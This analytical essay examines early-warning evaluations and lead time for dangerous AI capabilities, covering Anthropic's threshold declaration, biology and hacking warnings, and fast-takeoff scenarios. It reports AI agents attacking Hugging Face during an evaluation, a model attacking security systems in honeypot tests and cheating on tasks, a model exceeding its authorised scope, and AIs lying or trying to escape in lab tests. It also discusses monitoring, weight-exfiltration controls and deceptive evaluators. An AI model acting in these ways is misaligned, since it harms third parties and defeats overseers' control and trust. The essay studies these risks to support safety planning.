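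Forecasts can also be too low. thezvi reports that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected AI to speed up research by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, and that METR's team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration either. A threshold based only on expectations would have given these forecasters no warning. Anthropic's wording, "observe or expect", is better because either an observation or an expectation is enough to meet the threshold.

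The main argument against acting on expectations is that outsiders can't check them. Zinner points out that the filing doesn't identify the future models or give the size or date of the expected acceleration. If the acceleration doesn't appear, outsiders won't be able to tell whether Anthropic's forecast was wrong or the expected date hasn't arrived.

A company can also choose a convenient moment to announce an expectation. As of early November, Anthropic planned to go public later that month, according to Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. A company about to sell shares has a legal reason to disclose a risk in good time, and some investors may like to hear that its research is accelerating. Neither shows that Anthropic was insincere, but a declaration made under these conditions is weaker evidence about the technology than one based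 on published measurements.

On balance, Anthropic was right to allow a declaration based on expectations, because a false alarm does relatively little harm and a late alarm could be disastrous. It could let outsiders check its forecasts without publishing them at once. Before training its next model, for instance, it could give METR a predicted range for the model's AECI score and the date by which it expected the result. METR could later publish whether the score fell within the range. After several models, outsiders would know how far to trust Anthropic's expectations without learning any of its research methods.

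### What changed afterwards

Little changed in public at first. On 5 November, McCandlish promised a report in the coming weeks on how fast Anthropic was progressing, how it stood against the policy, and what new steps it would take to strengthen safety and security. In the 10 November filing, Anthropic wrote that it was still assessing the data and "evaluating the implications" of meeting the threshold. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page. When Rodriguez covered the filing, Anthropic had not yet explained what it would do.

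The policy already contains plans for this stage. Under what it calls "eyes on everything", Anthropic intends to record all critical AI development activity and have AI systems search the records for security threats and worrying behaviour by both people and models. It also aims to make its own testers better at getting round its models' safeguards than all the participants in its established bug-bounty programmes combined.

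The records are the most urgent of these measures because staff can fix a weak safeguard later but can't go back and record what an AI system did during unmonitored research. In the filing, Anthropic warns that as Claude speeds up the work, the company may lose track of some of its own processes, and people may find them hard to understand and control.

The way Anthropic met the threshold may also have left some of its other commitments inactive. Its duty to get outside review of a heavily redacted risk report depends on a particular model having crossed the threshold, and its conditional promises to delay development depend on a model having crossed it or being about to. Anthropic has declared that the company has met the threshold but, at least in its published assessments, no individual model has. It could remove the ambiguity by stating that a declaration based on expectations triggers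 the same duties as a model crossing the threshold.

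## Checking how much warning past evaluations gave

Anthropic declared its AI research threshold met too recently for us to judge whether the warning came in time. But developers issued earlier warnings about biological weapons and hacking, and we can compare the dates of those warnings with when each developer began treating the threshold as reached.

The interval between those dates is only a proxy for lead time, because nobody knows how late protection against either danger could have come and still worked. The table also includes two cases about propensity, which have no threshold, so their second date is the date of the harm or the planned release.

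| Case | First official warning | Threshold treated as reached, or event | Time between | Response in between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, biology | 24 February 2025 | 22 May 2025 | 87 days | Filters against weapons work and over 100 security controls |
| OpenAI, biology ("High") | 25 February 2025 | 17 July 2025 | 142 days | Early safeguards on models below the threshold |
| OpenAI, hacking ("High") | November 2025 | 5 February 2026 | About 78 days | Planning as if every new model might be High |
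| OpenAI, hacking ("Critical") | 7 August 2026 | 1 September 2026 | 25 days | Pause in less secure work, stricter isolation and monitoring |
| OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face | None specific to the danger | Attack on 11–13 July 2026 | None | None before the attack |
| OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra, exceeding its authority | Test date not public; press report on 28 September 2026 | Planned release in October 2026 | 3 to 33 days from the press report | Release shelved |

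The 42-day response in the earlier example would have fitted into the first three intervals, but the 97-day version only into OpenAI's 142 days.

### Biology

Anthropic and OpenAI issued their biology warnings within about a day of each other. According to Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet System Card*, the model was well below the threshold for ASL-3, the company's protections against capable attackers short of a state. But in trials, the model gave people some extra help on harmless tasks that stood in for weapons work. Anthropic saw a "substantial probability" that its next model might need ASL-3 protections. The card was public by 24 February 2025, when Wu linked to it in a short blog post, *Claude 3.7 Sonnet* (2025).

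Anthropic tested six versions of the model, starting with an early one, much as Shevlane and colleagues had proposed. It reported the highest score any version reached to its decision-makers.

Anthropic announced its ASL-3 protections on 22 May (Crouse, 2025, *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules*) and applied them to its next model, Claude Opus 4. One of the security controls limits how fast data can leave the computers that hold the weights. At one megabyte a second, for example, a terabyte of weights would take nearly 12 days to copy out, which would give staff time to notice. Anthropic aimed this control at thieves, but it would also slow a model trying to copy itself.

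Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) says the company began putting the protections in place because it expected upcoming models to need them, and that this let it develop and test them before they were necessary. That is plausible, but the company had already made significant progress by February, so the work took longer than 87 days. It also wasn't complete in May. Anthropic called its limits on outgoing data preliminary, and that month it narrowed the security standard to exclude more kinds of insider. A developer starting from nothing and working to the original standard would have needed more notice.

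OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025) reported that several tests suggested its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats, and that the company expected them to cross that threshold in the near future. OpenAI repeated the warning on 18 June in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025). By then it was running early versions of its safeguards on models such as o3, and had used them to fix problems in how its staff reviewed suspicious conversations. Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, expected some of o3's successors to reach the High level, according to SiliconANGLE (2025).

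On 17 July OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, a system that browses the web and carries out tasks, as High. The agent did no better than earlier models on questions about troubleshooting virology experiments, but on ten very hard questions that depended on searching the literature, it got four right, while o3 averaged 1.5. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive evidence that the agent could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm. It reasoned that several recent improvements, each of which might look minor, could together take a model over the threshold.

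That reasoning is sound, because otherwise a developer could reach a dangerous level in steps too small to trigger an alert. But it also means OpenAI could reasonably have chosen an earlier model. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* dates its evaluation of o3 to 16 April 2025. If OpenAI had treated o3 as High on that day, the interval would have been 50 days instead of 142.

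Biology is also an easier case than autonomy, because a developer can wait to launch until its safeguards are ready. In its February system card, OpenAI did not forecast when its models would reach the High level for autonomy. It rated deep research "medium" because the model was good at well-specified programming tasks but poor at realistic AI research.

### Hacking

In November 2025 OpenAI judged that its programming model GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had not reached the High threshold for hacking ability, but expected a model to cross it soon. The 78 days in the table run from 19 November, when METR published its report on the same model.

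The warning followed a steep rise in test scores. In a capture-the-flag exercise, a model has to break into a deliberately vulnerable system and find a hidden piece of text. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) gives scores of 27% for GPT-5 in August and 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November. According to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025), scores improved partly because models could work longer on their own, which makes brute-force attacks practical. If OpenAI had not tested between August and February, its first warning would have come at the same time as the High designation.

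From December OpenAI planned as though each new model could reach High, so it no longer had to predict which one would. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5.2 System Card* placed the company's next programming model below the threshold. On 5 February 2026 OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High, which it described as a precaution because it could not rule out that the model had reached the threshold. Yet Fortune (2026) quotes a post by Altman calling it the first model that "hits" High. A historian relying on that post would record a confirmed capability for 5 February, although the system card supports only a suspicion that the model had reached High.

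The 25 days between OpenAI's two announcements about Critical show how long the company took to confirm the danger, not how long it had to prepare. The warnings in 2025 were about future models, but on 7 August 2026 OpenAI was describing Astra, which it was already using internally. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company had tested Astra over the previous few days and decided only the night before that it couldn't rule out Critical capabilities. It could hardly have published the result sooner. But a Critical model needs safeguards during development, so the deadline for having them in place may already have passed.

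ExploitBench, an existing benchmark that measures how well a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks, was inconclusive for Astra. The model scored 100%, and OpenAI was concerned that it might have seen some of the material before. OpenAI therefore assembled a new set of 20 recently disclosed flaws and had experts assess Astra on well-protected software. Developers can shorten this part of the response by preparing harder tests in advance.

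OpenAI did have an earlier sign. If the High designation counts as an alert for Critical, the company had 183 days of warning, from 5 February to 7 August. The evidence suggests that it prepared better for attacks by customers than for attacks by its own agents. It strengthened its safeguards against misuse with each launch in that period, but acknowledged in August that its monitoring had not covered every training run or internal task in which models used tools. OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on what it considered the riskiest work, and it introduced much of its stronger isolation only after the Hugging Face attack.

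### The Hugging Face attack and GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face on 11–13 July 2026, during an evaluation of hacking ability. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to OpenAI's August technical report, the company found on 20 July, about a week after the attack ended, that its own agents had probably been responsible. Fortune (2026) reports that the agents used GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model that OpenAI has since deactivated. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol High, which is below Critical, the company's top danger threshold.

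OpenAI later built a test that could have given a warning. It used the hardest tasks from the July evaluation as honeypots, to see whether a model would attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing its assigned task. Without its production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol attempted such an attack in 56% of the simulated runs, while Astra never did. At that rate, five independent runs would have had a 98% chance of revealing at least one attempt by GPT-5.6 Sol.

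METR published its report on GPT-5.6 Sol on 26 June, so the model existed at least 15 days before the attack. That would have been too little time for a large security programme, but probably enough to isolate or postpone one evaluation. OpenAI also believes, based on later tests, that its production safeguards at the time would have prevented the attack, but it was not using them where the agents were working. Extending protection takes substantial computing power, though. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it monitors.

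The missing test is easier to identify afterwards. OpenAI's staff built it from an incident they had already studied, but before July they would have had to pick this scenario out of many. GPT-5.6 Sol did show a less specific sign, cheating so often on METR's tasks that its estimated time horizon depended mainly on how METR scored the cheating. OpenAI's High and Critical levels measure capability, so cheating alone would not have raised the model's level. A developer that wants to act on such a sign needs a separate trigger for it.

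Propensity tests did affect a release later in the year. On 28 September, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, after the model did not reliably stay within the scope its operators had authorised in internal tests. OpenAI may have known the results for some time before the report appeared, so the interval in the table is a minimum.

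Holding back the model was an improvement on July, when OpenAI learned of its agents' behaviour only after they had harmed another company. The decision protected customers and the public from the risks of releasing the model, but the July attack happened during internal testing.

The case also shows how quickly a good propensity result can go out of date. On 1 September OpenAI called Astra its most aligned model yet, partly because it had never misbehaved in the new honeypots. Less than a month later, the press reported that a closely related model, GPT-6.1 Astra, was not reliable enough to release. OpenAI may have applied stricter standards after July, so GPT-6.1 Astra wasn't necessarily worse than OpenAI's earlier releases. Still, a developer should repeat propensity tests on every new version rather than rely on the previous version's results.

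### METR's judgements about autonomy

METR's main public judgements in 2025 were that dangerous autonomy was not yet close. *Progress Report June-August 2025* (METR, 2025) describes METR's evaluation of GPT-5, published on 7 August, as covering near-future models as well as GPT-5 itself. METR concluded that further incremental development of similar models was unlikely to pose risks through automated AI research or self-replication.

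On 19 November METR reached a similar conclusion about GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It estimated the model's 50% time horizon at 162 minutes, with a range from 75 to 350 minutes. METR then extrapolated the trend aggressively over the next six months and judged that the risk would remain low if trends held. It couldn't rule out a sudden break in the trend, such as from a new algorithm or an especially large increase in computing power.

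A planner can use this kind of judgement as an all-clear that expires. Six months from 19 November is 181 days, so if a response takes 97 days, the developer has to start preparing unless evaluators renew the all-clear within 84 days. METR's next listed evaluation of an OpenAI model came out on 26 June 2026, 38 days after the six months had ended. In February and March, METR had assessed OpenAI's internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report*, which partly filled the gap.

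Time horizons rose quickly after the November report. METR estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. On 8 May, it added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart at 16 hours or more. An increase from 2 hours 42 minutes to 16 hours in 170 days would mean a doubling every 66 days, faster than METR's shortest published estimate of 89 days.

Much of that apparent speedup may come from the new tasks METR introduced in January. On those tasks GPT-5 has a time horizon of 214 minutes, longer than the 162 minutes the stronger GPT-5.1-Codex-Max got on the old ones. From GPT-5's 214 minutes to Mythos Preview's 16 hours, the time horizon doubled every 126 days on average. Growth could have been faster, because 16 hours is only a lower bound, but these figures don't show a clear break in the trend.

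METR's conclusion about risk appears to have held for the six months it covered, though the evidence is weak. In February and March, METR found that agents could plausibly start small rogue deployments. This is consistent with a low risk of catastrophe, but it suggests that part of the danger had arrived within about four months. The absence of a catastrophe is only slight evidence that the risk was low, because even a 10% risk would have left a 90% chance that nothing happened. METR's judgement also relied partly on OpenAI's statements about the model's training and expected capabilities, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published report.

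Forecasters were much less accurate about the pace of growth. In June 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute published a median forecast of 3.4 hours for the best 80% time horizon at the end of the year. By May the best model had already reached 3 hours 6 minutes. If horizons double every four months, the best model would pass 3.4 hours about 16 days later and reach more than 10 hours by the end of December. The forecast would be right only if the doubling time exceeded four years.

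The respondents answered in April and May, and some may not have seen the latest result, so their median forecast is poor evidence that they expected such a large slowdown. But a developer that used the forecast to schedule its response to a 3.4-hour alert could have been more than six months late. It should have used the measured trend and updated its schedule after each new result.

### Why the record is hard to interpret

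Developers choose when to launch their models, which makes their warnings look better timed than they may have been. In both biology cases and the first hacking case, the company treated the threshold as reached when it launched a model with the required safeguards, so the response appears to have finished exactly on time. If Anthropic had needed another month to respond in 2025, it might have launched Claude Opus 4 a month later. The table would then show 117 days of notice, and the slower response would have made the warning look earlier.

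The companies also set the thresholds themselves, and only Astra's designation rests on a finding that the model had crossed one; the other three were precautions. The true crossing could have come months later, making the notice longer than the table shows, or earlier, if the tests missed some of what the models could do. In February 2026 Anthropic still found the biology evidence too ambiguous to show whether the risk was high. So nobody can count the false alarms among these warnings or use the cases to estimate the false-alarm rate *f* in the earlier formula.

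Four designations are too few to give a reliable success rate. Even if all four warnings had come in time and the cases were independent, a method that gives enough notice only 47% of the time would produce that result about one time in 20. The cases are not independent, since three come from OpenAI, and it is doubtful that the warning in the Critical case came in time.

No catastrophe has shown when protections against biological weapons or large-scale cyberattacks had to be ready. For the Hugging Face attack, the measures had to be in place by 11 July at the latest. That case had no lead time, but it doesn't show that warnings usually fail. A successful response prevents the harm that would have revealed the deadline, so the cases with a known deadline will mostly be failures.

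Developers could make future cases more informative by also publishing the dates when a test first gave a worrying result, staff confirmed it, each protective measure started working, and the model first had access to tools or outside systems. Outsiders could then calculate the response time for each measure and compare it with a deadline inside the company. If a developer also published the forecast it made before each training run, outsiders could check how often its models reached an alert threshold earlier than it expected.

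## Testing the plan against very fast AI progress

The lead times calculated so far assume that AI improves at a fairly steady pace. That assumption would fail in a fast takeoff, and some people conclude that early-warning evaluations would then be useless.

1. Evidence that settles whether AI is dangerous appears only when AI is already close to the danger threshold.
2. AI that capable also speeds up AI research, so the rest of the distance takes less time than any response.
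3. A warning can affect a decision only if somebody has time to act on it.
4. Early-warning evaluations therefore affect no decision.

A safety buffer of two capability doublings lasts eight months if capabilities double every four months, but only two months if they double every month. With the same test and staff, a four-month response would finish four months before the buffer runs out in the first case and two months after it runs out in the second.

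A warning helps only if there is time to act on it, so the argument depends on when useful evidence appears, how much AI progress would accelerate, and whether every response takes months.

### Where the argument comes from

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished takeoffs lasting decades or longer, months or years, and days or less. In the fastest kind, people could use only what they had prepared beforehand. In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, wrote that he expected no equivalent of a fire alarm for AI as capable as humans. When a fire alarm sounds, everyone knows at once that it is acceptable to leave, whereas people who only smell smoke tend to wait and see whether anyone else looks worried.

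Yudkowsky and Nate Soares returned to the subject in *Will there be warning shots?*, written in August 2025 for the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They point out that an AI a tenth of the way to superintelligence doesn't destroy a tenth of the planet. They recall people arguing around 2010 that the world would surely take notice if an AI lied to its creators or tried to escape. AI systems have since done both in laboratory tests, and Yudkowsky and Soares describe the response as a collective shrug.

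They also think people could draw the wrong lesson from a disaster. A system able to kill everyone wouldn't make clumsy mistakes first, so any disaster that people survived would probably come from a weaker one. If a terrorist used a weaker system to make a biological weapon, AI companies might argue that they should hurry to build better defences against pandemics.

The best-known opposing view is Paul Christiano's. In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), he expected world output to double over some four-year period before it first doubled in a single year. People would then see several years of obvious economic upheaval before the most extreme changes. But a takeoff can be gradual in this sense and still leave a developer little time. According to thezvi's *Quickly, There’s No Time*, Christiano said in November 2026 that very rapid progress was likely very soon and that AI systems could take over within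 6 to 12 months, and he called for a pause.

### Whether useful evidence comes too late

A developer rarely needs conclusive evidence. In the earlier comparison of two tests, the rough early one was worth much more than the accurate late one. Imperfect evidence has sometimes built up over months, as it did before OpenAI first treated a model as having High capability in hacking.

The claim about late evidence is more convincing for abilities that could arrive abruptly, since nobody can guarantee that a precursor will come first. The claim also assumes that people would act on evidence if it were clear enough, which Yudkowsky and Soares themselves doubt. They predicted that when AI systems tried a little harder to escape, it wouldn't be news. OpenAI's agents then attacked Hugging Face, which was widely reported, and OpenAI held back its largest training run.

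People did react after an attack on a real company, but only for weeks. That suggests the bigger difficulty is getting people to act on imperfect evidence, and a commitment made in advance can help with that.

### How fast a takeoff could be

In the usual fast-takeoff scenario, AI systems do AI research and produce better systems, which then do the research faster. This software feedback loop can move quickly because developers can put a better model to work on research almost immediately, whereas new chips and factories take years. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) assesses this scenario in detail. Its 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and people at OpenAI and Anthropic.

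Chan and colleagues' estimate of the AI workforce shows why the effect could be large. OpenAI can generate on the order of 10 trillion tokens (short pieces of text) a day. In one set of research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens in a run of up to eight hours. Dividing the daily total by this figure gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers, an estimate that Chan and colleagues say could be off by a factor of ten either way. The calculation assumes that an expert-level system would cost no more to run than today's systems.

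More researchers don't guarantee faster progress, because the easiest ideas go first. Suppose *A* is the quality of AI software, *λ* measures how much faster progress becomes with more research labour, and *β* measures how much harder new ideas become to find as *A* rises. If AI does all the research and the effective workforce grows in proportion to *A*, then

growth rate of *A* is proportional to *A*^(*λ* − *β*)

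Progress accelerates if *r*, the ratio of *λ* to *β*, is above 1. Chan and colleagues take central estimates of *r* between 1.2 and 1.9 from earlier work on three fields of AI research. Averaging across the fields gives *λ* = 1.40 and *β* = 1.01, so each doubling of *A* takes about 76% as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, roughly the current figure for software improvements alone, progress becomes ten times as fast in about 17 months, and a year's worth of progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks.

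The result depends heavily on *r*. With *β* fixed at 1.01, the 17 months become about 31 if *r* is 1.2 and about 9 if *r* is 1.9. The 90% ranges for two of the three fields include values below 1, at which progress would gradually slow instead. The historical estimates may also be too high, because computing power grew quickly over the same period and may have caused some of the progress.

Other obstacles could slow progress even if *r* is above 1. Nobody knows whether the computing power needed for experiments grows in proportion to the size of the largest training runs, but if it does, the limited data available suggest that software alone can't produce a fast takeoff. Long training runs, which can take three months or more, and tasks that remain hard to automate may also limit progress. Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought and colleagues have shown that sufficiently rapid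 automation could in principle overcome hard tasks, but their model covers advances in hardware as well as software.

In 2025 Davidson and Tom Houlden guessed that a software-driven takeoff had about a 60% chance of compressing more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance of compressing more than ten years into less than one. If capabilities now double every four months, three years of progress in one year would mean a doubling every 40 days, and a two-doubling buffer would last about 80 days. With ten years of progress in one year, the buffer would last about 24 days.

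### Whether the loop is strong enough yet

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask when acceleration would sustain itself, meaning that it would continue even if developers stopped adding staff and computing power. They multiply three quantities and check whether the product exceeds 1:

return to research × extra research effort from more capable models × extra capability from better algorithms > 1

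Cunningham and colleagues put the return to research at about 1 and the effect of better algorithms on capability, measured by the Epoch Capabilities Index, at about 6.5. The feedback loop between AI capability and AI research therefore sustains itself if one more point on the index makes research at least 15% more productive. Anthropic's models gained 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8, and the company's staff reported that Claude had made them about four times as productive, which works out to 9% a point. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, so the loop was probably well below the threshold, though getting stronger.

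A newer figure makes that harder to judge. The fourfold estimate dates from April 2026. Six months later, Anthropic's staff put the benefit at about 12 times in informal polls. If the models gained 7.5 points in between (15 points a year), the return over that period was about 16% a point, just above the threshold. If they gained twice as many points, the return was under 8% a point. Staff estimates aren't reliable enough to show which case is right.

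METR's finding that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled doesn't contradict Cunningham and colleagues' conclusion. A loop too weak to sustain itself can still add to progress while a company hires people and buys chips. To tell whether the loop can sustain itself, an evaluator would need to know how fast progress would be if the company stopped hiring and buying chips.

An acceleration can also be temporary. Suppose training requires two processes that each use half the computing power. If AI cuts the computing power needed for one of them to almost nothing and can't improve the other, training becomes at most twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt. They also think AI may accelerate first in narrow areas where a computer can check the answer, such as optimising code, without becoming much better at other work. Research inside a laboratory could then speed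 up a great deal before the wider economy changed, which would make Christiano's economic upheaval a less reliable warning.

### Forecasts that moved by years

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, revised its predictions several times within a year. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than its previous model had, largely because the group expected AI to speed up research less before that point. The dates for this version come from 一色, *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？*. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) then moved the forecasts earlier after new results on time horizons, and *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) moved them earlier again after METR's report on Anthropic.

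| Date of forecast | What the group expected |
|---|---|
| December 2025 | Full automation of coding in May 2031; superintelligence in July 2034 |
| April 2026 | Full automation of coding in mid-2028, according to Kokotajlo |
| August 2026 | A 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029, according to Kokotajlo |
| November 2026 | A superhuman AI researcher probably in 2027; a 35–65% chance before 2028 of AI that can automate all white-collar work |

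A superhuman AI researcher is roughly a system that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. This milestone is harder than full automation of coding, so the forecasts moved by more than the difference between the dates. All the November forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows progress much.

Lifland and colleagues calculate from METR's estimates that AI has sped up progress at Anthropic to 1.7 times its historical rate. In August, their most aggressive model gave less than a 4% chance of such a speedup by November. Their methods now give dates from February 2027 to mid-2028. The earliest comes from the full model restricted to cases that match METR's estimates, and the latest from a simple extrapolation of researchers' own reports of how much AI helps them. They published quickly and warn that the modelling may contain errors. thezvi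 puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 below 50%, though not far below.

The November forecast relies heavily on one assessment of one company, and that assessment's central estimate could be far off. But the December forecast was wrong about how much AI would accelerate research before fully automating it, which matters a great deal for lead time. A developer should check whether its plan would work at several speeds of AI progress instead of planning around either date.

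### Which side of automation the danger lies on

A fast takeoff shortens some buffers more than others. The table uses the central estimate from Chan and colleagues, in which the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later doubling is 24% shorter than the one before.

| Doublings since full automation | Months since full automation | Time the next two doublings take |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 7.9 months |
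| 3 | 10.5 | 3.5 months |
| 6 | 15.1 | 1.5 months |
| 9 | 17.2 | 0.7 months |

These are doublings in training efficiency, which may not match doublings in time horizon, but any measure that accelerates this way follows the same pattern. A four-month response fits comfortably only in the first row.

The danger threshold for AI research lies at or before full automation, so its buffer falls in the slower period before the first row. Other dangers may come much later. For example, it might take several more doublings before a model can keep copies of itself running despite a determined effort to remove them. If evaluators set an alert two doublings before that danger, the developer might get six weeks' notice. The developer would do better to treat the handover of AI research as the deadline for both dangers, because that is the last point for which it can expect months of notice.

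Even the first row may be optimistic, because it assumes that progress will be no faster when full automation begins than it is today. If partial automation had already doubled the pace by then, two doublings would take just under four months, leaving no time to run the test.

### Measuring research while it happens

One way to gain time is to measure the research instead of waiting for the model it produces. If training takes three months, a warning sign in the research can appear at least three months before anyone can test the finished model. That is three quarters of a doubling of extra notice if each doubling takes four months, and three doublings if each takes one month. Early measurement therefore becomes more valuable as progress speeds up, provided that training still takes as long. Much of the advantage disappears if developers instead keep improving the same model without a new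 training run.

Chan and colleagues want companies to report the fraction of research contributions that come from AI, the pace of improvements in algorithms, and how they divide spending between people, experiments and running AI researchers. They found that existing reporting rules either don't adequately cover the use of AI in a company's own research or don't specify which indicators to report. Cunningham and colleagues propose an inexpensive survey in which a company would ask its research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, and twice as much of both. If doubling the researchers alone would help very little, adding many automated researchers may not help much either.

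Input measures can also be misleading. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months, which is a doubling about every four weeks. But the share may have started very small, and a company can use computing power on agents whose work it later discards. An alert based on inputs should therefore also include some measure of what the research achieved.

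Time horizon has the opposite weakness, since evaluators don't know what value corresponds to automation. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) note that it is unclear whether any finite horizon would mean that AI had automated coding. They prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up software engineers. That measure is closer to the danger, but it depends mostly on what the engineers report.

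### Earlier alerts and earlier preparation

A developer could also set its alert further below the danger threshold. In the earlier buffer example, with a danger threshold of 160 hours and eight months to cover, steady one-month doublings would require an alert at 19 minutes. But if progress has been accelerating, earlier doublings took longer. At the rate in the table, the last five doublings before the threshold took 1, 1.3, 1.7, 2.3 and 3 months, counting backwards. Eight months then contain about 4.6 doublings instead of 8, so the alert should be set at about 3.4 hours.

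That figure is much more reasonable, but OpenAI's GPT-5 passed it in August 2025. A developer that takes this scenario seriously has therefore already had its warning and should be preparing now.

Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*, reached a similar conclusion by considering how long safety measures take. They say that before AI automates most of a company's research, the company should thoroughly understand how it trains and tests its models, even if agents do much of that work, and be able to detect agents using large amounts of computing power without permission. They define this threshold as the point where losing its AI agents would hurt the company more than laying off half its engineers and researchers. Before AI can improve itself rapidly to catastrophic levels, the company should also have strong security and a way to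 tell its government quickly about new dangers.

Clymer and colleagues estimated in April 2025 that most safety practices need more than two years of preparation. A developer that began that month would not have those practices ready until after April 2027, which may be too late if Lifland and colleagues are right. A developer that waited for a clear warning before starting would finish even later.

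Preparation also makes a later warning more useful. With a two-doubling buffer, a four-month response works only if doublings take at least two months. If the developer has already done the slow work and can activate its measures in two weeks, the same buffer is enough for doublings as short as one week. The developer then uses the evaluation to decide when to activate measures it has already built. Chan and colleagues recommend that governments likewise prepare their powers in advance and activate them as evidence emerges.

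The obvious objection to planning for a fast takeoff is that it may come years later or not at all. If a warning would probably come too late, the developer has to act at once or accept the risk, and acting at once can be very disruptive if it means halting research for years. Most preparation is much less disruptive. thezvi sensibly argues that any plan should work if the crucial events come in 2027 and still have a fallback if they don't. Better logging and rehearsed shutdowns meet that test, but emergency measures that exhaust the staff within six months don't.

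### Slowing down

Even in a fast takeoff, a developer could respond by stopping its research. A software-driven takeoff runs on the developer's own computers, and OpenAI needed only about two and a half hours to stop its training run in the September emergency. Even if capabilities doubled every week, a developer could stop in time if it was willing to and the model had not already escaped. Stopping would postpone the irreversible decision while people work on the other protective measures.

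A developer that pauses early in a takeoff falls much less far behind its rivals. Suppose a developer needs four months to respond but its buffer will last only 1.5 months, as in the third row of the table, so it has to pause for 2.5 months. A rival that carries on would complete more than four doublings during the pause, making its training about 20 times as efficient. At the start of the table, the same 2.5 months would give the rival only about half a doubling. A company that waits until progress is very fast will therefore find it hardest to pause when it most needs to.

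Companies could reduce this problem by slowing down together. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for this in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026). He proposed placing outside evaluators within AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating internationally. Anthropic committed only to the first step. Lifland and colleagues want to go further, with an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement.

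Chan and colleagues suggest that governments consider forms of slowdown such as a limit on how much capabilities can increase in a given period. If companies agreed to no more than one doubling every four months, a two-doubling buffer would again last eight months, even if research could have gone faster. Evaluations would then also be needed to check whether each company was keeping to the limit. Existing tests would need to improve first, because METR's time horizons are no longer reliable for the leading models.

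A developer could also wait before using each improvement in its own research. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models this delay as one of the factors that set the pace of the feedback. Suppose each new model joins the research after a month and makes it 1.3 times as fast. Research then becomes ten times as fast in about nine months. If evaluators take an extra month to test each model before it joins, the same increase takes about 18 months. The developer gains about nine months, and customers can keep using the models already on sale.

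All these measures depend on rivals adopting them or being too far behind to matter. Governments would need ways to verify an agreement, and Chan and colleagues warn that a government could abuse its powers by slowing every company except a favoured one. Delay also postpones the benefits of better AI, including new medicines. The case for slowing down is strongest when a company can name the protective measure it is waiting for, because everyone can then see what the delay is for.

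### Which evaluations remain useful

In a fast takeoff, an evaluation's value depends on how quickly it gives a result and what response follows. The table is based on an assumed buffer of two doublings.

| Doubling time | Length of buffer | Evaluations that can still help | Evaluations that come too late |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 8 months | Quarterly capability tests, with a four-month response | Quarterly tests that take longer than a month to run and confirm |
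| 1 month | 2 months | Weekly automated tests and measures of research inputs, with a response ready within a month | Quarterly tests; research tasks that take months |
| 1 week | 2 weeks | Continuous monitoring that can halt training or restrict agents | Tests whose results experts need weeks to judge |
| No gap between sign and danger | None | Tests of safeguards completed beforehand | Every test meant to give advance notice |

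METR's assessment of Anthropic took about eleven weeks, so with one-month doublings, a similar evaluation would end after the buffer ran out. Embedded evaluators could save some of that time because they would already know the company and its data. They would still have to understand the research, and Barnett and Thiergart worry that once AI does most of it, human evaluators may no longer know which abilities to test for.

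Using AI to run the evaluations would save more time, but a deceptive model could then help conceal a danger. Clymer and colleagues advise developers not to rely on AI systems to assess safety evidence without a compelling reason to trust them. A developer could establish some of that trust beforehand by planting faults in research code and checking how many its AI reviewers found.

Propensity tests and safeguard tests need less advance warning because a developer can run them before a takeoff begins. If testers show that an agent can evade the monitoring, the developer can fix the monitoring at any speed of progress. But a good result goes out of date sooner when progress is fast. A model from three months ago is less than one doubling behind the current one if the doubling time is four months, but three doublings behind if it is one month. In the faster case, a safeguard that worked against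 the older model may fail against the current one.
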